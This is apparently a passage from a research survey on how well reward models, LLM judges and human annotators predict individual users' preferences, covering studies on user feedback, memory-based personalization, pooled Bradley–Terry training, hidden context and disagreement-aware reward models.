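In a second test, closer to ordinary use, Peng and colleagues took 948 replies from WildChat conversations kept out of training and checked whether reward models scored those with positive reactions above those with negative ones. WildReward did this significantly better than the conventional models. The labels represent the reactions of the people who wrote the prompts, but a language model inferred those reactions from their next messages. WildReward also had an advantage because its training data came from the same website and labeling process as the test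 data. And because the test compares replies to different prompts, a model can score better by recognizing which requests usually disappoint people, which wouldn't help it choose between two replies to the same prompt.

People often reacted badly when a chatbot refused a sensitive request, so WildReward's developers used gpt-oss-120b to find negative reactions to refusals it classified as justified, and corrected 572 labels. Without this small correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy on benchmark items where refusing was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A reward model that passes a developer's safety test must therefore sometimes mispredict what users want.

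### Two good answers to an unfamiliar question

LLM judges performed closest to chance in a study of people reading about topics they knew little about. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 comparisons, the workers saw replies from two of four well-known assistants side by side and said which they preferred. The questions and preferences were their own, but the workers were paid, were limited to the listed topics and may not have needed the answers.

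Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge with no examples, picked the worker's choice 53.0% of the time, and Gemma-4 31B picked it 55.0% of the time. With 695 comparisons, the margin of error is close to 4 points, so Claude's result is compatible with guessing, and the difference between the two judges could be due to chance.

Training reward models on these comparisons did not help much. Chang and colleagues trained them on four fifths of the comparisons and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every comparison had been used for testing. Three language models of different sizes all reached about 55–56% accuracy. One reason may be that a few hundred comparisons is very little training data.

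Chang and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the high quality of the replies, which rarely contained errors that someone new to the topic would notice. Knowing which assistant had written each reply did not improve predictions either, so the assistants were probably about equally good. This is close to the hardest case for any scorer, and some of the workers' choices may have been random.

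Some of these choices were still predictable. The website had recorded each worker's mouse movements and, through a webcam, roughly where they were looking. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted 64.2% of choices correctly from these recordings and the lengths of the question and replies. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data. People tended to spend more time on the reply they liked and to read further into it.

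The 64.2% is probably somewhat too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features by fitting a forest to all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%, which still suggests that the text-only scorers missed some real preferences. But the recordings exist only after someone has started reading, so they cannot help a reward model score a reply nobody has seen.

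### Votes on working websites

The judges above read the same text as the user. With software, users can try the product, while a judge often sees only the code. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied 6,858 votes from July 2026 on a part of Arena where a visitor describes a website or game, two anonymous models each build it, and the same visitor votes for the better result. They dropped ties and votes from people who spent less than a minute or more than ten minutes with the sites, which should have removed many careless votes and some label noise.

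Gemini 3 Flash picked the voter's choice 65.6% of the time from the code alone and 67.6% with a screenshot of each site. Chi and colleagues then had another AI model operate each site for up to 30 steps, clicking, typing and looking at the results. With a record of these sessions, Gemini's accuracy rose to 69.1%. A second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, was no more accurate with either the screenshots or the session records. The researchers chose both judges partly for their low cost, so the results don't show what the most capable models of 2026 could do.

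The researchers also trained reward models on 20,160 earlier votes from the same service. These models reached about 68–70% accuracy from code and 70–71% with the recorded sessions. Given only code, they scored about 3 to 4 points higher than Gemini. The gap was much larger on PersonalRewardBench, where a filter had removed cases that were easy for the judges, although websites and chat replies may differ in other ways. In both studies, the training labels came from users.

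Showing reward models a recording of the product in use improved accuracy most for simulations and games. In a separate experiment on 3,327 votes about games, reward models given no code predicted the vote correctly 64.4% of the time from the opening image and 69.3% from about five seconds of play. Most of the gain came within the first four frames. Model size made less difference than the recording. When Chi and colleagues gave the reward models code but no recording, a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was only 1 point more accurate than one with 4 billion. Adding the recording improved accuracy by 1.4 to 1.6 points at every size they tried.

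## What do evaluators miss when the user knows more than the text shows?

A recording of a website or game can show an evaluator most of what the user saw, but facts about the user's life are harder to supply. An assistant with a memory feature stores some of these facts, and a developer can pass them to the evaluator. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether the stored facts are enough for an evaluator to pick the same reply as the user.

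### Replies with and without the user's memories

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account, which produced a profile of their habits and tastes and a list of recent queries. Participants then added events from the past month, such as a dinner or a work deadline. For each query, a search program picked nine stored memories that seemed related. One of three assistants wrote two replies, one with these memories and one without, and the participant compared them. The 821 usable judgments came from 87 people.

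One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memories, the assistant could only explain when each option makes sense and ask what "them" meant. With memories, it inferred that the user probably meant a film trilogy and suggested one film a night. The user slightly preferred this reply. Another participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. With memories, the assistant suggested starting at noon, when the user was usually most productive. Without them, it gave only general advice about choosing their best hours. The user thought the reply without memories was much better but did not explain why.

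Overall, access to memories did not reliably make replies more popular:

| Replies compared | Preferred with memories | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant told to use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Assistant told to use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Assistant told to use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
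| GPT-5.2, "where relevant" | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, "where relevant" | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, "where relevant" | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

Participants liked memories less when the assistant used them more eagerly. The difference between assistants was even larger, which suggests that how an assistant works personal facts into its answer matters a lot.

These percentages describe an unusual set of replies, because each participant judged only the 15 pairs that an LLM ranked highest for how much the memories changed the answer. In ordinary use, memories may leave many replies nearly unchanged. The instructions also told participants that the replies differed in how they used memory, which may have made them more alert to memory use than usual.

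### Evaluators with the same memories

The researchers tested evaluators on the 291 judgments in which the participant had called one reply much better. Participants preferred the memory-based reply in 131 of these and the reply without memories in 160, so always choosing the latter would be right 55.0% of the time. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, the LLM judge, the query, the nine memories and both replies. Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model, scored each reply separately, once with the memories in its input and once without.

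The last two columns of this table follow from the other figures:

| Scorer | Accuracy | Chose memory-based reply | Right when user preferred memory-based reply | Right when user preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% | 67.2% | 78% | 42% |
| Skywork with memories | 52.9% | 81.1% | 88% | 24% |
| Skywork without memories | 58.8% | 19.6% | 26% | 86% |

When Skywork's input included the memories, it missed three quarters of the cases in which the user clearly preferred the reply without them. When the researchers removed the memories, it made the opposite mistake about as often. One plausible reason is that a reply that ignores the memories looks incomplete when the prompt includes them, while a reply that mentions the user's noon routine looks unfounded when it doesn't.

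The memories changed which kind of reply Skywork favored but did not help it tell which users wanted that kind. If it had picked memory-based replies 81.1% of the time regardless of the user's choice, its expected accuracy would have been:

0.811 × 0.45 + 0.189 × 0.55 = 0.47

Skywork did 6 points better than this. Without the memories, the same calculation gives 53%, and Skywork again did 6 points better.

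With 291 comparisons, each accuracy has a margin of error of almost 6 points. The true margin is probably wider because each participant could contribute several comparisons. So none of the three accuracies is clearly different from 55.0%, but the evaluators' tendencies to choose or reject memory-based replies are far too strong to be due to chance.

Predicting the majority preference for each model would have been more accurate than any of the evaluators. Participants mostly preferred the memory-based replies when the model was GPT-5.2 or Claude, and the replies without memories when it was Gemini. Following these majorities gives the right answer in 187 of the 291 comparisons, or 64%. The comparison with the evaluators isn't fair, because the majorities are known only after seeing the votes, but it shows that the users' choices contained a pattern the evaluators missed.

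The judge's confidence and consistency were also weak signs of whether it was right. Its confidence ratings averaged 76.6 out of 100 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong. On the 226 comparisons where it gave the same verdict in both orders, it was still only 60.2% accurate.

### Learning from other users' choices

The researchers then built a reward model that splits the judgment into separate criteria and learns from users' choices how much each should count. To find the criteria, they showed an LLM ten comparisons at a time, with the user's choice marked, and asked it what could explain the choices. Five rounds produced about 50 suggestions, and merging the duplicates left 12 criteria in one run. Three concerned memory: how relevant the memories were to the query, whether they justified the reply's assumptions about the user, and whether the reply assumed more than the query called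 for. The other nine covered matters such as length, headings and whether the reply recommended a clear next step.

The model combines the results in a formula much like Bradley–Terry:

P(user prefers the memory-based reply) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

Each x is the result on one criterion, usually the difference between the two replies. The researchers standardized these results, so an x of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Each w is a learned weight, and b is a constant that captures a general leaning towards or against memory-based replies. Training is the same as for an ordinary reward model, except for an added penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset.

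These were the five largest weights when the researchers fitted the model to all 291 comparisons:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| More headings in the memory-based reply | +0.646 |
| Greater length of the memory-based reply | +0.571 |
| Relevance of the memories to the query | +0.386 |
| Assumptions that the memories justify | +0.323 |
| Unwarranted assumptions about the user | −0.201 |

If the two replies were otherwise evenly matched, an extra standard deviation of headings would raise the chance that the user prefers the memory-based reply from 50% to 66%, or σ(0.646). An extra standard deviation of unwarranted assumptions would lower it from 50% to 45%. Longer replies tend to have more headings, so the criteria overlap and the individual weights are only a rough guide to what users cared about.

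To test accuracy, the researchers divided the participants into five groups. They derived the criteria and weights from four groups, tested the model on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. The model was 72.8% accurate on these held-out users, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

The model and the judge had access to the same memories, and the model had never seen the test users' choices, so its advantage came from learning how other users choose. GPT-5.2 reached only 59.6% even when the researchers included the criteria in its instructions, because it could not judge well how much each one mattered to users.

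Using only the nine general criteria, the model scored 67.0%, about 9 points above the judge, so much of what it learned did not depend on memory. Adding the three memory criteria, the only part of the model that uses facts about the individual, raised accuracy by another 5.8 points, a net gain of 17 correct predictions out of 291.

The comparison with the judge and Skywork is somewhat uneven, because neither was trained on this kind of data, while the new model was trained on data from the same study, with the same three assistants and the same selection of pairs. Its lead over the judge is too large to be due to chance, but its 8- or 9-point lead over the rule based on which assistant wrote the reply is less certain. The new model might also do worse on ordinary conversations, where memories make less difference to the reply.

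### Too much personalization and too little

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) also found that LLM judges misread what people want from personalized replies. People rated 54.6% of personalized replies no better than generic ones. Every LLM judge gave higher average ratings than people did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a similar failure with a tool that writes personalized research reports. The researchers gave four LLM judges six worked examples and asked them to predict whether users had liked particular outputs. The test paired each disliked output with two liked ones, so always answering "liked" would be right about two thirds of the time. None of the judges did better than this kind of fixed guess.

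*PersEvalBench* (2026) suggests that instructing evaluators to value personalization less would not be enough to correct their judgments. It consists of constructed scenarios in which a reply uses too much, too little or the right amount of a user's history. When replies used too little, the evaluators called them over-personalized 26.6% of the time. On 100 scenarios that people also judged, two human annotators each recognized 94.4% of the under-personalized replies, while the best evaluator recognized 63.9%. When evaluators mistook too little personalization for too much, they cited real facts from the user's history in their explanations but misjudged whether those facts applied to the request or how much they mattered.

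The 94.4% does not measure how well people could predict an actual user's choice, because the scenarios have intended answers and real users' preferences do not. But the errors in both directions suggest that evaluators have trouble judging when a personal fact is relevant. The weights in the memory study address part of this problem by making the value of a memory-based reply depend on how relevant the memories are.

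### What users add in their next message

Users often supply the missing information after seeing a bad reply. Someone who asked for a plot of their data may then write that the vertical axis needs a label. Transcripts that include such reactions can be fairly informative. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), an LLM read 432 customer-support conversations, and its estimates of satisfaction had a correlation of about 0.65 with the customers' own ratings. Only 6% of the company's customers had left a rating, and the LLM's estimates suggested that the rest were less satisfied on average, so transcripts can also give some information about people who never leave a rating.

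WildReward, described in the previous section, learned from whether users' next messages were positive or negative. Researchers disagree about whether the content of those messages can also improve an assistant's replies, and the main issue is what an evaluator can see.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations from WildChat and from the site that became Chatbot Arena. When a user seemed unhappy with a reply, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one based on the original request alone and the other based on the request, the first reply and the user's complaint. A reward model then compared the two.

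When given only the original request, the reward model preferred the feedback-informed replacement in just 19% of cases. This is not very surprising, since the replacement answers a complaint that was missing from the model's input. When the researchers added the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, so the model still did not favor the feedback-informed replacement.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models on 20,000 replacements of each kind. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the feedback-informed replacements gave better results in three of four comparisons and nearly equal results in the fourth. On WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users, they gave worse results in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8, compared with 51.7 for the other kind. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow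 explicit instructions less closely.

The researchers conclude that users' feedback is a noisy signal, and some of the noise is easy to identify. Many of the prompts that led to praise on the Arena site were attempts to get a model to do something harmful, and users gave the praise to encourage it. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to find feedback, was also unreliable. When they checked it against conversations they had labeled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback.

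### Are the judges at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, respond that the feedback is useful and the judges fail to notice the improvement. Their experiment uses two sets of flawed answers. For the first, they planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, such as reversing cause and effect or omitting an essential step, and had a language model write the user's complaint. The second contains 1,000 cases of real complaints from public conversation collections.

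A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, revised every flawed reply with and without the complaint. An LLM that could see the complaint then checked whether each revision had dealt with it. In the real conversations, including the complaint raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen3-8B's from 26% to 53%.

Another LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The crucial cases are those where, according to the check, only the feedback-informed revision had fixed the problem:

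| Flawed replies | Reviser | Judge preferred feedback-informed revision, all cases | Same, when only that revision fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 54.0% |

When a planted error was the only difference between two replies, the judge chose the correct one 97–99% of the time. It did much worse on revisions, which differ in many ways. Revisions written without feedback contained more changes of style, and the judge may have favored this polish and overlooked the error. Models were also worse at recognizing repairs they could not make themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired reply 87.7% of the time if it could fix the problem without help, and 72.2% if it had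 needed the complaint.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. The 34% and 54% figures depend on the LLM check correctly identifying which revision solved the problem, but in a sample of real conversations its verdicts agreed poorly with a human annotator's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

The table gives another reason for caution. With planted errors, restricting the test to cases where the feedback-informed revision should win raised the judge's preference for it by almost 30 points. In Gemini's revisions of real replies, the same restriction changed it by only 1.5 points. The judge may have missed the repairs in these conversations, or the check that selected the cases may have picked them almost at random. The researchers could not have people check the judge's verdicts to find out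 which, because the replies were too long and covered too many specialist subjects.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also used an LLM to filter out personal complaints, such as asking for a vegan version after requesting a pasta recipe. They kept the 48% of complaints that seemed to apply to anyone asking the same question, so their results are about general errors and omissions. A judge that cannot see the complaint should do even worse with personal wishes, since a request for a pasta recipe doesn't show that the user is vegan.

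Their explanation accounts well for the 19% in the earlier study but less well for the 48%, when the reward model was given the complaint. It leaves the poor WildBench results largely unexplained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but did not train any models on the feedback. Neither team asked the people who had complained which revision they preferred, so the dispute is still about models' estimates of what would have satisfied them.

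### How well other people do

Human readers also often disagree with the user. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), three annotators read conversations between Chinese-speaking users and people playing a search assistant. On a five-point scale, the annotators' median rating matched the user's exactly in only 33% of conversations. When a user had rated two conversations differently, the annotators put them in the same order 71–77% of the time. Experts judging pairs of replies did about as well. They agreed with 72% of users' votes, excluding ties, on conversations about images in *VisionArena* (2024), and with 73–83% of Arena votes in a test by Chiang and colleagues comparing GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models. The experts agreed with each other somewhat more often, 77% of the time in *VisionArena* and 79–90%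 in the Arena test. Emotional conversations seem harder to judge. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) found that readers' ratings of role-played chats with older, empathetic chatbots correlated only 0.32 with the chatters' own, while GPT-4's ratings reached 0.58. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of satisfaction ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for a single reader and 0.69 for the average of about five. Even a reliable average can differ from what the user thought.

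## What is lost when many people's labels train one model?

Training a pooled reward model amounts to averaging many people's labels. The errors this causes can fall on the same people again and again.

### Wrong about the same people every time

Suppose 70% of people prefer a short reply to a question, 30% prefer a long one, and nobody ever wavers. If d is the short reply's score minus the long reply's, the average Bradley–Terry loss over everyone's labels is:

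Loss = −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7:

d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

As with the career question, the fitted probability describes how the population is split, not how unsure any one person is. Collecting more labels would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to any individual's preference.

Over ten questions that divide people in the same way, the reward model predicts every choice correctly for 70% of users and every choice incorrectly for the other 30%. If each person instead chose the short reply 70% of the time, the model would make about three mistakes per person. Its pairwise accuracy would be 70% in both cases.

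If the model picked the long reply 30% of the time, it would match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma for a 51/49 split, where a developer can disappoint either 49% of users all the time or all users about half the time.

They compare prediction to a game in which one player guesses which reply a user will choose without knowing who the user is, and another guesses after finding out. Knowing the user can raise accuracy, as the ceilings calculated earlier showed, but only when it changes the guess. Suppose 70% of users choose the short reply with probability 0.9 and the rest choose it with probability 0.6. The short reply is then the best guess for every user, so both players always guess it and are right 81% of the time.

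### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility from a reply that mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so a reward model trained on all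 the labels scores the reply without it higher, by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

This model predicts 80% of choices correctly, the most any pooled model could. It is a poor guide for training the assistant, because comparisons record which reply people prefer but not how much they care. If low-income students gained only 2 points, leaving the grant out would be better on average, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

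With three or more replies, a pooled model can also go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. In this example, annotators compare every pair of replies equally often and always choose the one with higher utility for them:

| Reply | Utility for 55% of people | Utility for 45% of people | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
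|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 5 | 3 | 4.1 | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Long | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 22.5% | −0.99 |

The short reply has the highest average utility, and 55% of people prefer it to each of the others. The model still scores the medium reply highest because everyone prefers it to the long one. It gives the medium reply a 63% chance of being preferred to the short one, but only 45% of people prefer it, so the model's accuracy on that pair is 10 points below the pooled ceiling.

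When many people's labels train one reward model, its ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies the annotators saw. For instance, including a long reply in the comparisons can keep a short one from scoring highest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third reply's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This would happen even with unlimited labels.

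The theorem makes the idealized assumptions that the model can give every reply any score and that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Hidden context is also harmless when it adds the same kind of random variation to each reply's utility independently, because the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that combining labels did matter in Anthropic's data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together, then tested how often each model scored a harmful reply higher than a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into giving harmful replies.

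| Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the two standards cost about 4 points of accuracy on helpfulness, and the model still preferred a quarter of the harmful replies.

### Contested pairs look like agreed ones

In principle, a pooled reward model could at least show which comparisons divide people by giving the two replies similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested this on HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, and on MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as 10,461 pairs with four labels each, from 227 annotators.

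The researchers called a pair contested if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In samples the researchers examined by hand, differences in length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements, and factual or other errors to 14–24%. So most of the disagreement seemed to come from taste or different readings of the prompt.

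Researchers trained reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs of responses from each dataset. One model, trained on the annotators' majority ratings in HelpSteer2, scored the two responses in a pair an average of 1.57 apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 apart when they disagreed, and 1.34 apart when they disagreed and people on both sides had strong preferences. The average gap was 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied.

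Training Bradley–Terry models on every annotator's label, instead of the majority's, did not make small score gaps a better sign of contested pairs. The models became less confident about all kinds of pairs, including those on which people agreed. The researchers used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The models trained on all labels scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, no better than those trained on majority labels.

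This is consistent with the derivation above, which assumes many labels for the same pair. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree, and these models had not learned to do so. LLM judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge that could declare a tie picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

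### Teaching a model where people disagree

One remedy is to change the training loss. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had an LLM judge each training pair ten times and calculated a margin m from the votes. The margin is 1 if all ten votes agree, 0.4 for a 7–3 split and 0 for a 5–5 split. The loss becomes:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A larger margin pushes the model to separate the scores further, so it learns wide gaps for clear cases and narrower ones for subjective cases.

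To test this, three annotators estimated how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, and from 0.251 to 0.384 on the 34 of those that came from datasets not used in training. The samples are small, and the annotators were guessing other people's opinions. The method also depends on an LLM detecting when people would disagree, which the judge in *Diverging Preferences* did poorly.

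Another approach is to predict a distribution of scores for each reply. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, a reply has a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which should be larger when people disagree about the reply:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A developer can then avoid divisive replies by ranking them by a pessimistic estimate instead of the mean. In the jailbreak test, this reduced one distributional model's preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making it less accurate on helpfulness.

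*Diverging Preferences* trained this kind of model on MultiPref, however, and it matched only 53.3% of annotators' labels, compared with about 65% for ordinary Bradley–Terry models. Training on the full spread of labels, including ties and the strength of each preference, raised accuracy to 66.4%, only slightly above the ordinary models. The AUROC for identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on rose somewhat, to 0.615.

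Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* why choices alone are not enough to train such a model. Doubling every r and every s in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale of either. In their experiments, the plain mean-and-deviation model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. They set the scale by adding two rough labels per reply, one for whether its quality exceeded a low threshold and one for whether it exceeded a high threshold.

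With an LLM supplying these labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to 80.4% for a model trained on MultiPref, and from 79.4% to 83.8% for one trained on a similar dataset, HelpSteer3. Accuracy on the users' votes in PPE changed little, falling from 59.3% to 58.2% for the MultiPref model and rising from 60.9% to 61.4% for the HelpSteer3 model. Some of the gain on RewardBench may also have come from the LLM's ability to identify good replies, rather than from a better account of disagreement.

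A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits the ratings poorly when half of the annotators love a reply and half hate it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 24% of replies in HelpSteer2 had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their reward model can produce distributions of any shape. It starts from random numbers and turns them step by step into possible scores, a technique that many image generators use.

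The model's predicted distributions were closer to the annotators' ratings than a single score or one fixed distribution for all replies. They had several peaks for 63.2% of the replies that received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of the replies on which annotators nearly agreed, so several peaks are weak evidence that a reply is divisive. The model's average accuracy across benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 66.1% for an earlier model that used normal distributions.

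Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead trained several reward models so that the weighted share scoring a reply higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer the short reply, models with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. Two to four models matched the annotators' splits better than any single model that always picks one winner. That comparison is easy to win, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that gave the short reply a 70% probability would match this split exactly. But with several models, a developer can train a different assistant on each and let users choose.

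All of these methods can describe a divided population, but none shows which side a particular user is on. If they produce one ranking for everybody, the pooled ceiling still limits their accuracy.

### How many people should supply the labels?

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels could get 500 from each of 20 people or one from each of 10,000. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training labels can be from its average loss over all users, when m raters give n labels each:

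Bound = [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / 3m

W is how much the loss varies, on average, among one rater's labels, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. The value of g depends on the desired confidence and is about 3.7 for 95%. Collecting more labels per rater shrinks W/n but leaves B unchanged, so only adding raters can reduce the effect of differences between people.

Suppose W is 0.08 and B is 0.02, on a scale where the loss runs from 0 to 1:

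| Raters | Labels from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.009 |

Even unlimited labels from the 20 raters would leave the bound at 0.167. With many raters, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes about four times as many people.

The bound is a guarantee and does not predict a model's accuracy. It also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the users, so hiring thousands more annotators from an unrepresentative group would not make it apply. In practice, a reward model can do well with few annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators labeled data for its models. One of those models picked the user's choice in 70.6% of PPE votes, the best result in a comparison by Wang and colleagues that included GPT-4o.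 But the annotators helped curate a much larger collection of preference pairs, so the model probably learned from many other people's preferences too.

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest with one label per rater. Collecting labels this way is good for estimating average performance but useless for learning what any one rater likes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers cannot sort unidentified users into groups with similar tastes if each may have made only one comparison. A developer who wants to personalize a reward model therefore needs many raters, several labels from each, and a record of who gave which label.

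The number of replies users compare at once also matters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that choices between two replies cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a population, even with infinitely many users, if each user makes a limited number of choices. Rankings of three or more replies can, even if incomplete. PRISM's opening ratings can provide such rankings, but single votes on Chatbot Arena cannot.

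## Does a good average hide people or groups who are predicted badly?

If a reward model is right 65% of the time for nine tenths of users and 45% of the time for the rest, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 45 = 63%. The average alone doesn't show that the model does worse than a coin toss for a tenth of users.

Evaluators can look for such people in two ways. They can divide users into groups, perhaps by country or by what they tend to prefer, and calculate worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group the model predicts least well (45% in this example). They can also calculate accuracy separately for each user and look at the distribution to see how widely it varies, which doesn't require groups.

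Pooled reward models follow the majority, so they probably predict the choices of some people with unusual tastes badly. Much of the research on "bias" or "unfairness" in reward models doesn't test this. Some studies find that a model gives lower scores to texts connected with certain groups, and others find that its scores resemble some groups' opinions more than others'. Neither finding shows that the model mispredicts the choices of people in those groups.

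### Lower scores for some groups' texts

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared how eight reward models scored the abstracts of research papers. They treated eight academic fields, including physics and economics, as occupational groups and collected 2,000 papers from each. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the reward models scored the real one. The researchers argued that a fair model should give every field the same average score, since experts had written all the abstracts.

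For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages, and most of the models ranked the fields similarly.

To compare the models, Song and colleagues divided the difference between each model's highest and lowest field averages by its overall average. The result ranged from about 10% to 263%, and the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest values. The researchers concluded that better reward models are also fairer, but this measure depends on where a model's scale starts. If the field averages run from 1 to 2 and the overall average is 1.5, the disparity is 67%. Adding ten points to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged but cut the disparity to 9%.

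Even a real difference between fields need not cause any mispredictions, since users choose between replies to the same prompt.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) helps separate the harmless part of such a difference from the part that could matter, by keeping the reply fixed and changing only the race or gender in the prompt. The reward model scored the reply about 0.24 points higher when the prompt specified a white person instead of a Black person, and also when it specified a man instead of a woman. This shift applies to every reply, so it cancels out in comparisons between replies to the same prompt.

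A smaller effect does not cancel out. The model scored a reply higher when paired with the version of the prompt that had produced it, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. It therefore favored replies tailored to the person's race or gender, whether or not the person would like them. A 0.15-point increase on the Bradley–Terry scale would raise the predicted chance that a user prefers such a reply from 50% to 54%.

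### Opinions that resemble some groups' more

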